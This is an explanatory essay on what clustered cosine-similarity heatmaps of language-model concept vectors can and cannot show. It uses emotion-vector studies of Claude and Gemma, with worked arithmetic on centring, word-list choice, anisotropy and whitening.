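# What clustered similarity heatmaps can and cannot show about a model's concept structure

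## What the figure is and what it is taken to show

A clustered similarity heatmap is a coloured square table showing how alike the members of a collection are, with rows and columns ordered so that similar members sit side by side. A tree diagram often runs along its edge. Biologists have long used these displays to sort genes and organisms, and researchers who study the insides of language models now use them for concepts. They take the numbers a model computes for each concept, such as "fear" or "anxiety", compare every pair, and let a clustering program arrange the results. The resulting tree often looks like one a person might have drawn, with the fears on one branch and the joys on another, so readers may take it to show that the model organises its concepts much as people do. That conclusion can mean several different things, and whether the figure supports it depends on which one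 is meant and on how the researchers made the figure.

### From a network to a coloured table

A language model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It turns each fragment into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which revises them based on the surrounding text. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and uses lists of 4,608 numbers. An *activation* is the list that a model computes at one layer for one piece of input.

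Different passages about fear produce different activations, so researchers usually average over many passages to get a single list of numbers for the concept, called a *concept vector*. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow, and the same geometry applies to a vector of 4,608 numbers, which is too many to draw.

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths. For vectors a and b with n entries each, it is

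cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular arrows and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose that a toy network used only two numbers per activation, and that its vectors were (4, 3) for happy, (3, 4) for joyful, (−4, 3) for scared and (−12, 5) for afraid. The first three arrows have length 5 and the last has length 13. Happy and joyful score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Happy and afraid score (−48 + 15) / 65, or about −0.51. The scores for all the pairs make up a *similarity matrix*:

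| | afraid | scared | happy | joyful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| afraid | 1 | 0.97 | −0.51 | −0.25 |
| scared | 0.97 | 1 | −0.28 | 0 |
| happy | −0.51 | −0.28 | 1 | 0.96 |
| joyful | −0.25 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |

Coloring the high cells red and the negative ones blue turns the matrix into a *heatmap*. Here, two red blocks lie along the diagonal. If the rows and columns were in alphabetical order, *afraid* and *scared* would be at opposite ends of the table and the red cells for that pair would be in the far corners, but the numbers would be the same.

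Hierarchical clustering sets the order. The program starts with every concept on its own, joins the two most similar, and keeps joining concepts or groups until one group remains. If dissimilarity is one minus the cosine, afraid and scared join first, at 0.03, and happy and joyful join next, at 0.04. The two pairs then join at 1.26, if the program averages the four dissimilarities between them. A *dendrogram* is the tree that records these steps. The height of each fork shows how dissimilar the joined groups are, so the forks in this example are at 0.03, 0.04 and 1.26.

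### The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The running example is a figure that Anthropic published in April 2026 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging activations over short stories about each emotion and subtracting the average across emotions. The figure is a 171-by-171 table of the cosine similarities between these vectors, covering 14,535 distinct pairs and ordered by hierarchical clustering. The clustering groups fear with anxiety, joy with excitement, and sadness with grief. Emotions of opposite tone, such as joy and sadness, have negative cosine similarities.

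Sofroniew and colleagues also grouped the vectors using k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres, k, among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It then moves the centres and reassigns the vectors until the assignments stop changing. The researchers tried several values of k and reported the result for k = 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself named the groups.

| Group | Size | Some members |
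|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | blissful, excited, happy |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, patient, safe |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | grateful, hopeful, kind |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, smug, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, sleepy, worn out |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | furious, irritated, stubborn |
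| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, amazed, puzzled |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | guilty, lonely, nostalgic |

Most of the groups are what one would expect, and Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that they "align well with intuitive taxonomies of emotion concepts". Some placements are odder, such as awestruck with horrified and infatuated with worthless. The groups also vary in size, from 2 to 41 members.

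Another analysis used principal component analysis, which does not sort the vectors into groups. It finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation among the emotion vectors and the second for about 15 per cent. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are), and an earlier study had collected human ratings on both scales for 45 of the 171 words. Across those 45 words, positions on the first component correlated with human valence ratings at r = 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with human arousal ratings at r = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The same vectors therefore have three descriptions: an order taken from a tree, a flat list of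 ten groups, and a plane with two continuous axes. Agreement between people and the model on one of these does not show whether they agree on the others.

Sofroniew and colleagues put little weight on this geometry. They did not find it "particularly surprising". They expected that a simple embedding model, which assigns a vector to each text or word, might show similar structure if given their stories or even just the emotion words. They treated the result as a "sanity check" that the vectors carry emotional meaning. Their main argument rests on experiments in which they added emotion vectors to the model's activations and watched its behaviour change.

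Later work seems to support that caveat for the emotion families and for a good part of valence, at least in Gemma, but less so for arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure with 205,200 new stories on a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell then looked at the static embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that Gemma looks up for each word fragment before the first layer. Much of the structure was already there, including the emotion families and a valence correlation of 0.48. The arousal correlation was only 0.18 in the embeddings and grew with depth.

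*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for two smaller open models, with valence correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the best values over all layers, so they are slightly inflated compared with a result from one chosen layer. The arousal correlations depended on which model had generated the stories. They reached 0.45 with stories by Gemma and stayed at about 0.2 or below with stories by Apertus, whichever of the two models processed them.

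### Where the figure comes from

Researchers were clustering network activations into trees long before large language models existed. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network, which receives its own previous state along with each new word, to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 very short sentences. A program wrote the sentences from templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun". Each of the 29 words had an arbitrary code perpendicular to all the others, so the codes gave no hint of grammar or meaning. After training, Elman recorded the state of the network's 150 hidden units at all 27,354 word occurrences, averaged the records for each word, and clustered the 29 averages. The tree separated verbs from nouns, then animate nouns from inanimate ones, then humans from animals. These categories can only have come from word order, but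 the network may not have had to learn anything to produce them. In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that words of one category follow similar words, so averaging over contexts could give them similar vectors even in an untrained network. The footnote suggests clustering the single occurrences as well, to see whether each falls nearest to others of its own word.

The coloured table has a separate and older history, which Wilkinson and Friendly (2009), in *The History of the Cluster Heat Map*, trace to a hand-coloured chart of Paris districts from 1873. In 1957 Peter Sneath, a microbiologist who wanted to classify organisms by computer, proposed shading a similarity matrix to bring out its clusters. The format became famous through genetics. In *Cluster analysis and display of genome-wide expression patterns*, Eisen, Spellman and colleagues (1998) measured the activity of thousands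 of genes under many conditions, clustered the genes by similarity, coloured the reordered table of measurements and attached the dendrogram. By 2008 clustered heatmaps had appeared in more than 4,000 biological publications. Eisen and colleagues expected the method to spread to other kinds of large data sets, and it has. The concept heatmap is closer to Sneath's in one respect, because it colours the similarities themselves rather than the original measurements. When biologists cluster DNA sequences, the tree represents a real history of descent. Eisen and colleagues pointed out that gene activity has no such underlying tree, and they used the dendrogram as a convenient way to sort rows. To check that the sorting had not produced the blocks of colour, they scrambled the data in three ways and clustered it again, and no similar blocks appeared.

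### Four claims

Hollowell is similarly cautious about the emotion heatmap, treating the clustering as a way to order the display, not as evidence of the correct way to divide the space. Other readings of such figures go further, and four of them are worth distinguishing.

Claim 1 is that related concepts have similar vectors. In Hollowell's data, the nearest neighbours of "afraid" are "scared" (cosine 0.987), "frightened" (0.983) and "terrified" (0.933). This claim is about pairs of concepts, so one can check it without clustering, by comparing the cosines of related pairs with those of unrelated pairs.

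Claim 2 is that the vectors fall into separate groups, as the ten named families of emotions suggest. This requires more than similarity between neighbours. On a colour wheel, each colour resembles the ones next to it, as orange resembles red and yellow, but there is no gap where one family of colours stops and the next begins. The wheel therefore satisfies claim 1 but not claim 2. Evidence for separate groups has to show that few vectors lie between them.

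Claim 3 is that the groups nest in a tree. This goes beyond claim 2, since ten well-separated groups might all be equally far from one another and so form no larger branches. In Elman's network, dragon belongs with the large animals, the large animals with the animals, and the animals with the animate nouns. Elman called the structure hierarchical but "soft", because some categories had blurred edges. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) provides a stricter case, in which OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, was taught a known taxonomy through further training. Clustering the model's vectors by cosine distance recovered the taught tree perfectly after this training, but not before.

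Claim 4 is that the model uses the tree when it computes. For example, a model might learn a new fact about robins and extend it to sparrows more readily than to salmon. Claim 4 is true of the model if it does this through whatever its vectors for birds have in common, but false if it does so only because it has read many sentences that mention robins and sparrows together. A table of similarities cannot distinguish these cases, because it records the model's state but not what later layers do with it. The evidence has to come from behaviour, above all from altering the vectors and observing the effect. To test claim 4, the alteration has to target the branches that connect many vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues changed the output by adding a single emotion vector, which is evidence about that vector rather than about the branches.

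Each claim needs its own evidence, and the step from claim 3 to claim 4 may be the easiest to take without noticing. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava (2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database that organizes English words into broader and narrower categories, also tend to appear near each other in text. Nava proves that, under mild conditions, this regularity alone gives simple word vectors a geometry that splits into broad branches and then finer ones, and finds the same pattern in Gemma 2B. A model can therefore have a tree-like arrangement without any mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

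## From a model to one vector per concept

A concept heatmap needs one vector for each concept, but a language model computes a separate activation for every token it reads, at every layer. To reduce millions of activations to 171 vectors, researchers have to choose which texts, token positions and layer to use, and what to subtract. Any of these choices can add structure to the heatmap or remove it before anyone compares the vectors.

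### The recipe step by step

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 12 one-paragraph stories for each pairing of 171 emotion words with 100 topics, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. They then ran the stories through the same model and averaged its activations within each story over all tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) from the 50th onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then. Most of their results use activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Finally, they averaged over each emotion's 1,200 stories to get one mean activation, u, for that emotion.

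The next step is centring, which subtracts the average over all the emotions:

v(afraid) = u(afraid) − (sum of all 171 means) / 171

Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so the topics' own contribution is the same in each mean and cancels out. So does anything else all the stories share, such as being English fiction. This leaves the difference between stories about fear and the average story, which includes fear itself but also anything else Claude tends to write when someone asks it for a frightened character.

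The last step tries to remove some of this extra material. The researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the principal components of those activations. They kept the leading components, p₁ to p_K, that together explained 50 per cent of the variance, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them:

w = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − … − (v · p_K)p_K

Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold without this cleaning. In other work, cleaning can change the result substantially. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied the recipe to six Gemma 2 models and to their static embeddings. In the four smaller models, the embedding vectors had a valence correlation below 0.08 before cleaning and about 0.5 after it. Cleaning also lowered the arousal correlation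 of the embedding vectors in all six models, so it does not always strengthen existing structure. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, warn that cleaning may discard relevant information along with the noise.

The choice of layer can also change the results considerably. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and two-thirds of that is 17.33, which rounds to layer 17. In the base model, Hollowell found an arousal correlation of 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18.

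### Other places to find a vector

The simplest alternative, which needs no stories, is to give the model the word itself, perhaps in a short sentence, and take the activation at the word's last token. In a model that reads from left to right, this is the first position at which the whole word is available. The method takes little compute, but the vector also reflects the word's spelling, its frequency and its other senses. For example, a vector meant to represent "content" in the sense of "satisfied" also reflects the noun that means what something contains.

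Output vectors, also called unembedding vectors, require no texts. A model has one for each token in its vocabulary, 256,000 in Gemma 2. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final activation by each output vector, and a higher product makes that vector's token more likely. A heatmap of output vectors therefore compares words by the activations that lead the model to produce them. It covers only words that are single tokens, which in Gemma 2 means about 140 of the 171 emotion words.

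Output vectors and story vectors can differ. Hollowell scored Gemma's whole vocabulary against each story vector and recorded where the emotion's own word ranked. In the 27B model, the median rank was about 23,700 at layer 22 and about 3,900 at layer 24. The similarities among the emotion vectors changed much less. Even in layers 12 to 21, the table of their cosines had a similarity of about 0.90 to the table from layer 31, on a scale where 1 means identical. So a heatmap can look much like one from a later layer even at a layer where the "afraid" vector does little to promote the word "afraid".

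Sparse autoencoders are a third source of vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training finds these directions without a list of concepts supplied in advance, and people work out afterwards what each one responds to. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) studies a dictionary of about 16,000 directions for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, of which about 41 were active at a time.

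Li and colleagues grouped these directions by how often they were active together within the same 256-token stretch of a document, without using their geometry. Those that were active together also tended to point in similar directions, far more than in shuffled data. One large group responded mainly to code and mathematics. A block in a heatmap of such directions may therefore reflect subjects that appear in the same documents.

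Li and colleagues also found that an irrelevant property can hide structure. They expected the step from Austria to Vienna to be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern, but at first it was not, because the strongest direction in the early activations tracked word length and "Switzerland" is a long word. The steps became parallel after they projected out such irrelevant directions. They used the known relations between the words to choose which directions to remove, so some of the improvement was built into the method.

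Two papers by Jeong compare recipes directly. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong found that vectors taken while a small model writes an emotional text separate the emotions better than vectors taken while it reads one. The later paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), covers 20 emotions and a neutral category in twelve models. When every model read the same passages and Jeong took the activation at the last token, the similarity tables of five model families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong then varied eight choices in the writing-based recipe, including the number of prompts, the position, the layer and the centring. In both models tested, the correlation between tables from the same model fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, far below the correlation between different models that shared a recipe. Some of that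 drop may be sampling noise, and a single figure for eight choices cannot identify the one responsible.

### What subtracting the average does to the cosines

Centring changes the colours of a heatmap more than any other step, and simple arithmetic shows why. Take three concept vectors that share a component of length 3 and each have a part of length 1 at right angles to everything else:

a = (3, 1, 0, 0), b = (3, 0, 1, 0), c = (3, 0, 0, 1)

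Each vector has length √10 and each pair has a dot product of 9, so every pairwise cosine is 9/10 = 0.90. The heatmap is uniformly red. The average of the three is (3, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and subtracting it gives

a′ = (0, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓), b′ = (0, −⅓, ⅔, −⅓), c′ = (0, −⅓, −⅓, ⅔)

Each centred vector has squared length 2/3, and each pair has a dot product of −1/3, so the cosine between every pair is now exactly −0.5. The heatmap is uniformly blue off the diagonal, even though the three concepts haven't changed.

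The general rule follows because centred vectors add up to zero. Suppose there are n of them, all of length L. The squared length of their sum is zero, and it also equals nL² plus the dot products of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so those products add up to −nL². Dividing by n(n − 1)L² gives an average cosine of −1/(n − 1).

That average is −1 with two concepts, −0.5 with three, and about −0.006 with 171. So if a researcher adds more vectors of the same kind to the list above, the cosine between a and b rises from −1 towards zero, although their uncentred cosine stays at 0.90.

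The effect can still matter when the list is long, because large positive and negative values can cancel in the average. Suppose half the words are fear words with the vector (3, 1, 0) and half are joy words with the vector (3, 0, 1). The uncentred cosine between the two groups is 0.90. After centring, the fear words become (0, ½, −½) and the joy words become (0, −½, ½), so the cosine is −1. The heatmap then shows two perfectly opposed blocks, even though the original vectors are nearly the same and the parts that differ are perpendicular.

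Every row of a centred heatmap must also contain at least one negative cell. The other vectors add up to the negative of that row's vector, so their dot products with it add up to a negative number and cannot all be positive or zero. Removing neutral-text components does not change this, since the cleaned vectors still add up to zero.

A negative cell between joy and sadness means that their vectors differ from the average of this list in broadly opposite directions. In a list of 171 words, the arithmetic does not determine which pairs will be strongly negative, so it is informative that they tend to be pairs of opposite valence. But a negative cell cannot show that the model represents joy and sadness as opposites, or that the original activations point in opposite directions. The cell might also stop being negative if the list changed.

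Some studies use a different zero point. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the mean activation for neutral texts, so a negative cosine means that two emotions depart from neutral text in opposed directions. Adding a word to the list doesn't move this zero point. But the vectors may all share whatever distinguishes emotional from neutral writing, which would raise every cosine. Khan and colleagues compare each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven. This gives the centred vector multiplied by 8/7, so the cosines are identical to those from centring.

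For each model, Jeong selected the layer with the lowest average cosine among the 21 centred vectors, on the grounds that the emotions are most separate there. But the rule about averages implies that if the vectors are equally long, this average is −0.05 at every layer, regardless of how the emotions are arranged. Layers can differ on this score only because the vectors differ in length, so it is a poor guide to separation.

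### How the list of concepts can create groups

If the earlier colour wheel instead has 36 hues, one every 10 degrees, and each hue's vector points to its place on the wheel, neighbouring hues have a cosine of 0.98. Suppose a researcher keeps only nine of them: reds at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, greens at 120, 130 and 140 degrees, and blues at 240, 250 and 260 degrees. Every cosine within a colour is at least 0.94, and every cosine between colours is −0.17 or lower. The heatmap has three clean blocks because the researcher left out the oranges, yellows and purples.

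The same thing can happen when someone picks five mammals, five tools and five fruits. The blocks would show that the vectors group by these categories, which supports claim 1. They would provide little evidence about claim 2, because the list left out items that might have filled the gaps, such as a bat used as a club or a gourd used as a bottle. A fairer list would contain words chosen without regard to category, or deliberately include borderline cases.

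The emotion list is broader than that, but its choice of words still affects the figure. Each group of near-synonyms, such as afraid, scared, frightened and terrified, produces a red block, which is larger when the list includes more of them. Hollowell found that 93 of the 171 words fall on the unpleasant side of Gemma's valence axis. This imbalance came from the word list rather than the model, since the model placed the 161 words with human ratings no further towards the unpleasant side than those ratings predicted.

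Even the main axes can depend on the list of emotions. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* used 27 emotions and found valence on the first principal component, but arousal spread over several later ones. This seemed to conflict with the results for Claude and Gemma, where arousal was on the second component. Hollowell drew random sets of 27 emotions from the 171 and repeated the analysis on Gemma. In about two-thirds of these sets, arousal moved off the second component, and its median correlation with that component fell from 0.67 to 0.43. The model and the vectors were the same, so most of the apparent conflict probably comes from the length of the list.

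### How the texts can carry the categories

When Claude writes 1,200 stories about fear, it chooses how to portray fear. If it gives frightened and scared characters the same racing hearts and locked doors, the two sets of stories will be nearly the same text, and any model that reads them will produce nearly the same vector for both. The reading model may also have a concept of fear, but the heatmap would look similar if the model only registered the words.

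The story prompts forbid the emotion word and its direct synonyms. This keeps the label out of the text, but it also pushes the writer towards indirect cues, such as posture, breathing and tone of voice. In Hollowell's six-model study, ordinary vocabulary was enough to identify most of the emotions. The study divided the 100 topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion in one half to the same emotion in the other, using only word counts. The match was correct for about 88 per cent of the 171 emotions, and removing the single-word emotion names made no difference.

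In the original study, the same Claude model wrote and read the stories, so the figure may partly show how Claude writes about emotions. Hollowell used Gemma as the reader, which separates the two roles, but the stories still reflect how Claude divides up the emotions. Resampling the stories does not remove this influence, because Claude wrote all of them.

Hollowell also tested the vectors on 723 documents from outside the story collection, each of which strongly activated at least one vector. Emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91 between vector similarity and activation similarity. This is weaker support than the correlation suggests, because two vectors that point in almost the same direction will give almost the same score to any activation. If activations varied equally in all directions, the two sets of similarities would match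 perfectly by arithmetic alone.

Researchers can use texts written by people instead of a model, but the texts are still grouped into human categories. Khan and colleagues used GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people had labelled by emotion, and kept 7,417 comments with one label each. Vectors averaged by label therefore reflect the categories those people used.

### Two writers and two readers

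Van der Ben and colleagues tested the influence of the texts by changing the writer and the reader separately. They had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, or 1,539 stories per model, along with 40 neutral ones. Both models then read both collections. The researchers averaged the activations over tokens and stories, removed the neutral-text components, and correlated the first two principal components at each layer with human ratings of valence and arousal. The best layers gave these results:

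| Reader | Writer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.21 (layer 1) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.20 (layer 40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.43 (layer 36) |

Valence appears in all four combinations, but arousal depends on which model wrote the stories. Apertus also does better with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the explanation cannot be that each model does best with its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma varies the intensity of its stories more and includes more physical signs of arousal, but they did not test this. The stories also differ in length, averaging about 215 words for Apertus and about 144 for Gemma. The sample is small, with nine stories per emotion compared with 1,200 in the original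 recipe.

The two models also differ in the layers where valence appears. In Apertus, the correlation stays close to zero for most of the first half of the network, then jumps, passing 0.5 by layer 21 with either set of stories, and remains high to the end. In Gemma, it peaks early and then falls sharply, from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 with Gemma's own stories. A researcher who looked only at layer 17 would conclude that neither model organises emotions by valence.

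The emotions keep much of their overall arrangement despite the collapse. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the arrangements at different layers using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry up to rotation and overall scale. In Gemma, every pair of layers scored at least 0.73. Valence may therefore still be present after layer 16, but no longer as the direction of greatest variation. A heatmap, which uses all the directions, might change much less than the valence correlation.

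The published formula removes the neutral-text components but doesn't subtract the average over emotions. Omitting that step makes little difference to the principal components, because the standard method for computing them subtracts the average anyway. It could make a large difference to a heatmap of the same vectors, which might come out red almost everywhere.

### Different heatmaps for the same ability

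The concepts and texts are test inputs, and the figure shows how similar the model's responses to them are. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) prove in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that such similarities can change without any change in what a network can do.

The paper's simplest example has four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron responds with the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or with zero if that cosine is negative. Turning all four preferences by the same angle φ doesn't change what the network can do, because an adjusted readout still recovers every input perfectly, but it does change the similarities between responses. For test inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the cosine between the responses to neighbouring inputs is sin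 φ × cos φ. At φ = 0, the heatmap shows four unrelated items. At φ = 45 degrees, each item has a cosine of 0.5 with both its neighbours, so the heatmap shows a ring.

The general result applies when the inputs have a symmetry, a transformation that leaves the whole collection of inputs unchanged, as turning a circle does. Applying the transformation changes which response goes with which input, which gives a new code. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the new code does exactly as well as the old one on any task that respects the symmetry, if the readout changes to match. They also prove that the similarities stay the same for all possible inputs only if the new responses are a rotation or reflection of the old ones, a condition that many codes do not meet.

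The test inputs determine whether a researcher notices the difference. In the four-neuron network, the similarity between two inputs that activate the same pair of neurons does not depend on φ, so a set of closely spaced inputs could miss the effect. Inputs 90 degrees apart reveal it fully. Any difference between the two tables proves that the codes are not rotations of each other, but if the tables match, the codes could still differ on untested inputs.

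The effect also appears in networks that learn their own codes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. The similarity between responses to two fixed rotations varied with how each network's tuning happened to be aligned, but the quality of the reproduction did not. The effect shrinks with many broadly tuned neurons, and it is unclear whether emotion words have any exact symmetry like rotation. The study did not test language models. A more direct limitation of concept heatmaps is that they compare only the concepts on the list. Two models could agree on all 14,535 pairs of emotions and still arrange other concepts, or emotions missing from the list, quite differently.

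## What cosine similarity counts and what it misses

The cosine similarity of two concept vectors is a sum with one term for each position, or *dimension*, in their lists of numbers. Dimensions with larger entries contribute more to the sum, so a dimension with large enough entries can dominate the score even if it carries little meaning.

Suppose a toy model has these four vectors:

cat = (24, 1, 1, 1), dog = (16, 1, 1, 1), hammer = (24, −1, −1, −1), saw = (16, −1, −1, −1)

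The last three dimensions separate the animals from the tools perfectly. The first has nothing to do with that distinction, and might track where in a sentence each word tended to appear. The cosines depend heavily on what a researcher does to the vectors first:

| Treatment | cat and dog | cat and hammer | cat and saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| Centring | −0.68 | 0.68 | −1 |
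| Standardising | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the untreated vectors, the first dimension contributes 0.995 to the cosine between cat and hammer, and the other three together contribute −0.005. The whole heatmap is red. Cat is still closer to dog than to hammer, but by less than 0.01, so a little noise could reverse the order.

After centring, cat is (4, 1, 1, 1) and hammer is (4, −1, −1, −1). The first dimension still varies more than the others, so the heatmap now pairs cat with hammer and dog with saw. Standardising centres the vectors and then divides each dimension by its standard deviation, which is 4 for the first and 1 for the rest. This pairs cat with dog instead. Whitening, explained below, combines the three dimensions that always have equal values into one. The category and the irrelevant property then have one direction each, with equal weight, so cat is as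 close to hammer as to dog.

### Vectors crowded into a cone

Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. Their vectors often point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words or sentences have high cosine similarity. Researchers call this *anisotropy* and often measure it by the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of vectors.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to cosine similarity in four language models from 2018 and 2019. In each model, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the scores in the later layers. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. When they deleted a single dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines accounted for only 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones.

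The problem also affects newer models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models on seven sets of sentence pairs labelled with their correct similarity or relation. Nine of the models were crowded, including Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41 per cent of its variance in one dimension and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. On the crowded models, a measure that compares only the rank order of the entries had a correlation with the correct labels 0.053 higher than cosine's. On the ten well-spread models, no alternative improved on cosine by more than a negligible amount. Most of the well-spread models had been trained specifically to produce vectors that would be compared by cosine. Concept heatmaps usually come from ordinary language models, and most of those tested were crowded.

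Vectors can crowd into similar directions in one part of a network and not in another. *Lost in State Space* (2026) shows two heatmaps of ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. Both come from Mamba, a model that carries a running summary of the text, called its state, from word to word. Every pair scores about 0.9999 in the heatmap of final states, while the heatmap of averaged outputs has a mean score of 0.453 and a standard deviation of 0.328. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) nevertheless finds models of this type less anisotropic than transformers, the design behind most language models. A finding about a whole model, or a class of models, is therefore a poor guide to the particular vectors in a heatmap.

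Crowding also makes it hard to judge how large a cosine must be to be meaningful. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examines the vectors that successive layers of a Llama model add to its activations, which cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. The study measured the cosine between adjacent layers' contributions for unrelated tokens as a baseline for judging whether one layer was undoing the previous layer's work. The mean was −0.004 and the standard deviation was 0.033. A cosine of −0.1 would therefore be about three standard deviations below the mean for unrelated tokens, yet almost invisible on a heatmap's colour scale.

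### Repairs that change the picture

One repair is to delete the few directions in which the vectors vary most. When Parupudi removed the top ten from each crowded model, the cosine's average correlation with the correct answers rose from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely changed it. But on the well-spread models, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) also warns against treating crowding as purely a defect, since it may reflect a compression that helps a model generalise.

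Another repair subtracts a separate average for each kind of text. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that activations clustered by prompt type and task family, and that these clusters dominated the cosines between the concepts being compared. After the researchers subtracted each cluster's own average, the remaining angles better predicted which combinations of concepts the model would get wrong. But if all the animals in a concept tree came from one kind of prompt and all the tools from another, subtracting the averages would remove the difference between animals and tools along with the difference between prompts.

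*Whitening* is more thorough. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and no two dimensions are correlated. For a vector z, the whitened vector is

w = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. A direction with a hundred times the variance of another has the same weight after whitening.

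Whitening can erase all the structure in a concept heatmap. Once centred, the 171 emotion vectors span at most 170 directions. If they span all 170, and a researcher computes Σ from those same vectors and whitens them within that span, every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/170, or about −0.006. Fear would be no closer to anxiety than to joy. To avoid this, the researcher has to compute Σ from a much larger collection, such as activations on ordinary text, and the heatmap then depends on that collection too. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) guards against such side effects by comparing real whitened vectors with artificial ones that have the same covariance and go through the same steps.

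### Whether there is a correct geometry

All these repairs assume that some version of the cosine is the right one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training objective does not determine which one. The objective depends on output vectors only through their products with the model's final activations. Suppose two words have output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Tripling the first entry of every output vector gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If the first entry of every final activation is also divided by three, all the products stay the same, and so does every prediction. The two versions therefore score equally well on the training objective, although a heatmap would show the words as unrelated in the first and similar in the second.

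Ordinary cosines still often track meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests this is because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains networks, tends to favour solutions in which independent concepts are nearly perpendicular. The objection also applies more strongly to some parts of a network than to others. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that rotation and uniform scaling leave cosines unchanged, but unequal stretching does not. Queries and keys, the vectors that attention layers use to match words with one another, can be stretched unequally without changing what the model does. This stretching leaves the main activations unchanged, so it is no reason to reject a heatmap made from them.

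Park and colleagues propose a way to choose. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. An example is the change from English to French and the change from male to female, since all four of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" exist. They require the directions for such concepts to be perpendicular. They also assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its value on one of these concepts is independent of its value on the other. This leads to a family of possible measures, from which they choose the simplest, the *causal inner product*:

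⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

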